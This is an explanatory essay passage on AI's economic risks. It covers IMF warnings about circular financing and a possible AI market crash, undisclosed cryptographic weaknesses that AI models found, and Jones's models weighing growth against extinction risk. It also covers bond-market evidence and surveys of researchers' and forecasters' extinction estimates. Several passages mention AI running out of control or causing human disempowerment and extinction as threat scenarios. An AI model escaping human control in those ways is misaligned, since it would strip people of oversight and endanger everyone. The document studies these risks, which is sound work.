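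Georgieva was describing a weakness rather than predicting a crash. A few days later she said she saw no major correction in AI markets but expected "perhaps a little bit more" correction (EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026)). In June she had called an AI bust a "low probability, very high impact" risk, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Still, the IMF has become more worried. In April the IMF (2026) thought the financing arrangements between AI companies posed only a modest threat to financial stability. By October it listed an AI correction, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks as the three main dangers to markets.

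### How circular financing works

The IMF is worried about circular financing, in which a company invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the company's products. For example, a chipmaker might pay $10 billion for shares in a start-up that runs data centres. The start-up might then borrow another $20 billion and spend all $30 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker would report sales of $30 billion, although a third of that was its own money and nobody had yet paid to use the chips.

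If enough people then pay the start-up for computing, everyone does well. If they don't, the start-up fails, and its lenders sell the used chips for perhaps $9 billion.

| | Start-up succeeds | Start-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's shares in the start-up | $10 billion or more | Nothing |
| What the lenders get back | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Next year's chip order | $30 billion | Nothing |

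If a customer that a chipmaker has invested in fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the customer. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", as Stan (2026) explains in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, but those customers earn their wages elsewhere and rarely all go bankrupt at once.

Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, or 68 percent of the total, in return for commitments worth $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if the funded companies spent all $950 billion on meeting those commitments, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. Stan adds that a handful of companies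 hold most of the financing and most of the commitments, so a single failure could have large effects.

### How a loss of confidence would spread

Suppose a leading AI developer announced that its customers were spending much less than expected. It would cancel some of its planned data centres, and builders would cancel orders for chips, cooling systems and generators. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that America will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's October meetings. Halving that spending would remove demand worth 1.8 percent of American GDP. Asian exporters would bear part of the loss. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and such export booms have hidden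 weak consumer spending in the region.

Share prices would fall at the same time, so people who own shares would feel poorer and spend less. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell some to repay their lenders, pushing prices down further. Stan reports that hedge funds' equity positions and loans used to buy shares now equal about 15 percent of rich countries' GDP.

The defaults would probably start with smaller companies that rent out computing for AI, because they have more debt and lower profits. The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, started the boom with plenty of cash, but their spare cash is shrinking quickly. Georgieva (2026) notes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of company debt, has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years.

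Credit would then become scarce for companies that have nothing to do with AI. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that many lending funds have promised to provide money on demand. In a crisis, borrowers would ask for it just when the funds were short of cash, leaving less for everyone else. Banks might not be able to step in. In the IMF's test of a severe shock, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fell below the capital level regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Governments can also do less to help than in past crises, because they already have large debts and inflation is rising.

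This happened on a small scale in October, when worries about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits pushed down chipmakers' shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their share sales. The trouble did not spread much further, so a week of market losses is evidently not enough to start the whole sequence.

### What AI companies are earning

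Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Hardly any company in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s earned profits on that scale. Profits were also rising outside AI, and the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) attributes the rise in share prices before the war partly to surging profits in many industries.

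But Nvidia's profits show only that other companies are buying chips. Those companies' ability to keep buying depends on their own customers. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Some of that money pays for future models. OpenAI could reduce its losses by spending less on them, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

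OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend. The size of its revenue is also easy to misread. A widely reported September figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Investors who compare the two companies' headline figures may be comparing revenue counted in different ways.

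Customers are spending much more on AI than they did a year ago, but the danger is that investors have already put in money expecting even faster growth.

### How an AI crash would compare with 2000 and 2008

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, sees "echoes" of the dot-com boom in AI spending, according to GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*. One of them is circular financing. During that boom, Lucent and Nortel lent billions to young telecom companies that bought their telephone equipment, and lost much of the money when those companies failed.

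American share prices fell 49 percent after 2000 and 57 percent after 2007. American output hardly fell in the 2001 recession, but it fell by about 4 percent in the later one. Much of the difference came from debt. The losses from the dot-com crash fell mostly on shareholders, while the mortgage losses of 2008 fell on banks that had borrowed most of what they invested, and those banks stopped lending.

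An AI crash would probably be somewhere between the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. The IMF has estimated that shares are less overvalued than before the dot-com crash because earnings are stronger, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*. But the more AI companies rely on borrowing, the more a crash would resemble 2008.

In the worst of three scenarios that the IMF published in October, the AI boom collapses and cuts world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. If growth would otherwise have been about 3 percent, it could fall to about 1.7 percent. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that an AI sell-off combined with high energy prices would lower growth by 0.7 points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). World output would be about 1.3 percent smaller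 by the end of 2028 than without the shock. Neither organisation treats its scenario as a forecast.

These losses would be painful but would fall far short of an economic collapse. The estimates could be too low, because economists are bad at predicting how far a panic will spread. In April 2008 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by nearly 4 percent the following year, but it shrank slightly. Even so, a repeat of 2008 would be a deep recession followed by a recovery. A lasting breakdown would require governments to fail to rescue the banks, and probably another disaster at the same time.

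### Whether AI could disappoint investors and still be dangerous

This kind of crash would not rule out the far more capable AI that most arguments for extinction require. The crash requires disappointing profits, and even a very capable AI could be a bad investment.

Competition is the simplest reason AI developers could lose money even if their models are useful. Suppose AI can do a task worth $20 to a customer, and running it costs the developer $1. A company with the only such model could charge nearly $20. Three companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price was close to $1, and none of them would recover the billions it had spent on training. Customers would get almost all the benefit. Something similar happened in Britain in the 1840s, when investors lost fortunes on railways that went on carrying passengers for generations.

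The sums make this believable. Georgieva thinks AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. After ten years, that would add about 5 percent to world output, or roughly $6 trillion a year at today's prices. Investors who wanted a 10 percent annual return on the $10 trillion that America is expected to spend would need profits of $1 trillion a year, a sixth of the world's gain. They would also need enough to replace chips that become outdated within a few years, so many of them could be ruined even if AI transforms the economy.

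Although a crash would cut off investment, it might not delay superintelligence for long. Richer rivals could buy failed companies' chips cheaply, and a government that feared falling behind in military AI could pay for the research itself. The internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash of 2000, and AI could do the same, but with fewer companies controlling it.

Fear of dangerous AI could also cause the crash. In the IMF's worst scenario, investors lose confidence because AI earns too little, but the IMF adds that an AI program running out of control could have the same effect. A crash could also follow if governments adopted the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want in order to prevent extinction. Data centres built to train ever larger models would lose much of their value, and their owners might be unable to repay their debts. Stopping AI development therefore becomes more expensive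 for a government as investors borrow more to build these data centres.

### The weaknesses AI found in cryptography

AI could also damage the financial system if it became capable enough to break the cryptography that banks rely on. Banks can send each other money over public networks because cryptography hides their messages and lets them check who sent each one. A widely used method called RSA multiplies two secret prime numbers to make a public number. For example, the primes 53 and 61 give 3,233. Anyone can use 3,233 to check the owner's digital signature, but making a signature requires a key calculated from 53 and 61. A computer can factor 3,233 instantly, but in RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, the public number has 617 digits, and no publicly known method can factor it in a practical time. Anyone who could factor it could forge payment instructions or impersonate a bank.

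In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older version of RSA with 1,024-bit keys. One makes it possible to get around old protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Security experts had been telling people to abandon keys of that length for more than a decade.

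On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a potentially more serious problem in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how bad the weaknesses are. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use.

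Both companies and the British agency see no immediate threat to the public. The methods remain secret, so criminals have no instructions to follow. The findings also do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Even a real mathematical weakness can be useless to a thief. A shortcut that reduced the work of breaking a code from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would make the attack 268 million times faster, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

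Three days before the announcement, America's National Security Agency nevertheless urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses may not stay secret much longer than that, because if two companies found them separately, a third with similar models could probably find them too. Banks with decades-old software may take longer to switch.

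Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news. A thief who can forge a Bitcoin user's digital signature can take the coins, and no central authority can reverse the transfer. Bank customers are less exposed because a bank can freeze accounts, cancel suspicious payments and verify customers' identities in other ways.

A serious cyberattack could still turn into a financial crisis if people lost confidence in their banks. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning, although nobody had attacked its computers. If an attack locked people out of one large bank for several days, customers of other banks might rush to withdraw their money too. Georgieva warns that an attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could spread in this way. Software makers also have less time to fix flaws before attackers use them.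 According to Vamvakidis and Wu, they had almost no time in more than 70 percent of the cases reported in 2026, more than double the share in 2021.

The danger of an attack on banks grows as AI becomes more capable. The extinction arguments are also about more capable AI, whereas an investment crash could happen without it. An attack on banks could also start an investment crash by frightening people who had bought AI shares with borrowed money. But stopping payments permanently would be much harder than stopping them for a week. Forged signatures would let an attacker steal and spy, but banks could rebuild their accounts from backup records unless the attacker destroyed those too.

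## Economic models and market prices that cover both growth and extinction

The IMF's scenarios measure an AI crash in points of lost growth and leave out extinction. In 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of America's central bank, put both growth and extinction on one chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. The chart shows American GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. The first line rises at about 1.9 percent a year, the average rate through two world wars and the Great Depression. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The third rises steeply after a benign "singularity", in which machines learn to produce everything, and the fourth drops to zero because machines have killed everyone.

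Wynne and Derr call the chart's two extreme lines hypothetical and say that "little empirical evidence" supports giving them much weight. They add that the article expresses their own views rather than the central bank's. They find the extra 0.3 points more reasonable, which would make Americans only about 3 percent richer in 2050 than they would otherwise be. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that no model or regression produced the extreme lines. That is a fair reason not to cite the chart as evidence of danger, though Wynne and Derr never offered it as such.

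A chart of income also understates the loss from extinction. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, but the values that US policymakers place on a life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Comparing a boom with extinction therefore requires a measure of welfare that accounts for both.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, builds such a measure. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford who studies growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Another year of AI would make everyone's consumption 10 percent higher from then on. It would also bring a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each worth about six times what a person consumes in it. The gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 1 percent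 times 6, or 6 percent, so the risk is worth taking. In general, society should continue as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If δ were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent and society should never start. The break-even δ today is g/v = 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

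Even at 1 percent, society should eventually stop, because as people get richer they have more to lose and gain less from additional consumption. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

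| γ | Value of a year of life (v) | c when v reaches 10 | Years of AI growth | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Someone with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to become 55 times richer. Someone with γ = 2 would stop after less than five years. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) explains the difference by noting that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

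Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings 10 percent growth for good. If γ is 2, the welfare from a year of consumption is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of it for impatience and half because about 1 percent of people die each year. Adding up all future years gives:

Without AI, 2 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

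With AI, 10 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

With AI, infinite consumption: 7/0.02 = 350

With AI, 10 percent growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the welfare with AI is more than 325. For 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent, because welfare has a ceiling. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raise the highest acceptable risk to 29 percent. Cancer and extinction both shorten people's lives, so a cure for cancer can make up for some risk of extinction in a way that more consumption can't.

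The argument from longer lives assumes that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would justify taking less risk. The argument also assumes that people must take the risk now or never. If a safer AI could deliver the same cures ten years later, taking the risk today would gain only those ten years of better health.

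The answer also depends heavily on how much weight people give to the distant future. Jones tests a much lower discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with γ = 2. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if people live no longer than before, because there is more future to lose. But it rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because there is also more future in which to enjoy longer lives.

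Given these results, people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent within ten years. With γ = 2, a 10 percent risk would be twice the most that 10 percent growth could justify, but well below the most that doubled lifespans could justify. Paul Christiano puts the chance of a loss of control at 4 percent for the next year alone. That is more than double the break-even point for yearly risk, although some people might survive a loss of control.

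Jones expects an AI that could raise living standards enormously to also be the kind most likely to be able to kill everyone. In his models, people either get richer faster or die, and economic collapse plays no part.

### What reducing the risk would be worth

Jones later asked how much society should spend to make extinction less likely. The question at first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", according to DT Next. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid pandemic. America gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade.

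American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified if it reduced the risk effectively enough. In his full model, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if people care nothing about future generations.

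One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025. The right amount to spend on reducing the risk depends on what the money could achieve. Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario* takes a figure of 5.9 percent of GDP a year from Jones's results, for spending that would remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. The figure rises to 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. But nobody has shown that any amount of spending would remove a fifth of the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that safety research could succeed in time however much is spent.

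The $10 million figure works for small risks, such as the extra danger a worker would accept for higher pay, but it can't be scaled up to price extinction. Multiplying it by 340 million Americans gives $3,400 trillion. That is more than a century of American GDP, so nobody could pay it, and no one would be left to receive it after an extinction.

A scale based on money can also misjudge disempowerment. If GDP soared while people lost their influence, the measured damage could even be negative. When Stix and colleagues ranked 12 loss-of-control scenarios, they used economic damage as a rough measure of how severe and lasting each would be, and left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

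None of this work can establish how likely extinction is. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would reduce it to 51 percent. If the initial chance were 25 percent, the same policy would reduce it to 14 percent. Gan takes these starting points from people's judgements of the risk rather than estimating them. The models can still help a reader who already has a probability in mind decide what to do about the risk.

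### Why a boom and extinction would both raise interest rates

Investors put money behind their expectations, so market prices may reveal what they believe about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, recommend watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People save partly because they expect to need the money later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people felt that way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. The formula is:

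r = ρ + δ + γg

The real interest rate is r, and ρ is impatience, the return people want merely for waiting. As in Jones's model, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. Here γ measures how much people dislike having very different amounts to spend at different times. With ρ at 1 percent:

| What investors expect | Rate if γ = 1 | Rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
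| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 6% |
| No growth, 2% yearly extinction risk | 3% | 3% |

A high interest rate on its own could mean that investors expect either an economic boom or human extinction. Share prices are also hard to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise or lower their prices.

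An expected economic collapse would instead lower interest rates, since people who expect to become poorer want to save more. The last row of the table combines a stagnant economy with a serious danger of extinction. If γ is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent, the same as in a safe world with ordinary growth. Interest rates could therefore look normal even if investors feared both economic collapse and extinction.

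The test is also much better at detecting a boom than a moderate risk of extinction. Suppose investors saw a 10 percent chance that everyone would die in the next 30 years. The annual return on a 30-year bond would rise by −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary economic news can move rates that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect 10 percent growth soon, but they can't rule out that investors see a 10 percent chance of extinction.

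Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates, both in inflation-protected bonds from several countries and in forecasts covering 89 countries. But those data contain nothing close to the 30 percent growth that the researchers use to define transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related exception. If AI kept inventing new things that people badly wanted, even very rich people would still value extra money. In that case, a boom might not raise rates, but expected extinction still would.

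### What bond prices show

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. Rates have since risen, and on 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate in America was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Basil Halperin in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, that rate implies growth of 1.75 percent, slightly below the historical average.

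Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably adding to it. He concludes that investors give little weight to 30 percent growth in the next decade or two, but says that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. The IMF was worried about rising bond yields in October. But even if the real rate had risen another point since March, it would still be below 4 percent, far from the 11 percent that goes with 10 percent growth.

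The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how rates changed when news about AI arrived. They compared the yields on American government bonds, meaning the annual return to someone who buys at the current price, before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

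To find out whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also found that yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which a public forecast of AGI's arrival moved earlier, but not around the 13 after which it moved later. The result is strongest in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release and weaker over 30. Leaving out any single date makes little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant.

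This is the opposite of what the formula predicts if faster AI progress makes either a boom or extinction more likely. Under a simple version of the theory with γ = 2, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the study, that extinction and abundance have identical effects on prices because money is useless in both cases.

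Reassurance about extinction is an unlikely explanation. Thirty releases at 0.098 percentage points each would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 points. Their estimate would have had to start at least that high, or rise again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than long-term inflation-protected ones, so something else must have changed too, possibly expectations of inflation.

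Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though AI makes the economy grow faster. A model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), assumes that AI can do most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. This happens because the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. This resembles the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates could instead rise because people compete to own as much as possible before AI arrives.

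Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news about AI makes the American government a safer borrower, because faster growth brings in much more tax but hardly raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors took this fully into account. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. That weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because much of the predicted fall in yields comes from lower expected inflation and less uncertainty about the government's finances.

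Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Extinction risk explains this pattern poorly, since a dangerous model would be at least as worrying if everyone had a copy. Maresca's explanation fits better, because a freely available model spreads the gains more widely. The bond studies are thus better evidence that investors care about AI's effect on the economy than that they have any view about human survival.

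### Whether investors could profit from being right

Using interest rates as a forecast assumes that investors who know better can profit by correcting them. If a company's shares are too cheap, an investor can buy them, wait for the price to rise and use the profit to make bigger bets. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) is the theory that prices reflect all available information. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that this kind of correction fails for transformative AI, because an investor who bets correctly that it will arrive early ends up either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

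It makes sense for people who expect extinction to save less and spend more now. Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, as the theory predicts. But one person's decision not to save has no visible effect on interest rates, and a bank will lend only what it expects to get back. The people most convinced of the danger therefore have little influence on prices unless many others come to agree with them.

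An investor could profit if others came to agree in time. When the 30-year real rate rises from 2.75 to 3.75 percent, the price of an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment after 30 years falls by about a quarter. Someone who had bet against that bond could collect the money and spend it before any disaster. Such a bet makes sense for a future like the one in *AI 2027*, where the boom lasts long enough for investors to notice. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the economy could look normal until the end, investors would notice too late for anyone to collect. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against a coming boom than against a sudden extinction.

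Investors can also be wrong. They misjudged mortgages before 2008, and they have never had to price a technology that could do nearly all human work. Some of the best-informed companies are investing in the expectation of much faster growth than bond yields imply. Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest technology companies are forecast to roughly double their capital spending in 2026, and that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Bond investors and technology companies may both be acting sensibly on different beliefs. But if the companies are right about growth, today's long-term interest rates are too low and would mislead anyone who used them as a forecast.

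## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

It is hard to tell from bond prices whether investors expect humanity to survive, so researchers have also asked people directly. Typical estimates of the chance of extinction, or of something about as bad, range from less than half a percent among superforecasters to 25 percent among leaders in AI safety. Economists expect only modest changes in growth even if AI becomes extremely capable.

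### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. They asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

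The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. For example, if five researchers say 0, 2, 5, 15 and 60 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.4 percent. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

Two other randomly chosen groups got slightly different questions. The median was still 5 percent when the question added "within the next 100 years", but it rose to 10 percent when the question covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. People probably find a disaster easier to believe in when the question includes a cause.

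Researchers' answers have changed little over time. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a figure of 2 percent from a separate survey in 2019, and in 2023 the figure was 5 percent again. AI improved enormously over that period, so the answers may reflect a general feeling that disaster is unlikely but possible more than a judgement about the technology.

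Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never explained how AI would kill everyone. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, which organised the survey, had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and considers AI a major threat to humanity.

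Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest. She also found that the median was still 5 percent among people who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

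This is a good answer to the complaint that worried people distorted the result by replying in large numbers. But it supports Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents had not analysed the risk carefully, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but thinks they matter mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

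Few AI researchers mentioned existential risk when a team at University College London asked them, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers, which came from more than 90 countries, mentioned existential risk, compared with 7.1 percent that mentioned jobs. Another 4 percent were about controlling AI or giving it the right aims, and 1 percent were about people losing power. The most common worry was that criminals and other malicious people would use AI to do harm.

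Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, which is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction could still worry more about fake news, because it is already a problem. The London survey may also be less representative, since only 4 percent of the people contacted replied, compared with 15 percent for Grace's survey.

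*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Neither result can be converted into a probability, because researchers can favour caution without expecting disaster, and one person's "moderate risk" may be 1 percent and another's 30 percent.

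### What forecasters and safety leaders answered

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, spent months on their answers, while most survey respondents spend a few minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, organised the tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Longterm Wiki, and paid them for persuasive arguments as well as for accurate forecasts.

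In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median chance of extinction from all causes combined, including nuclear war and disease, as 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 percent.

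Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence neutrally, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs. The participants most worried about AI gave unusual forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years, when events could have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

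That pattern fits wishful or fearful thinking, but it also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that life could look normal until a superintelligence acts. Someone who sincerely held that view would make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, while only a fifth of the superforecasters did. One reader suggested that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. Superforecasters make forecasts as a hobby, so joining the tournament was less unusual for them.

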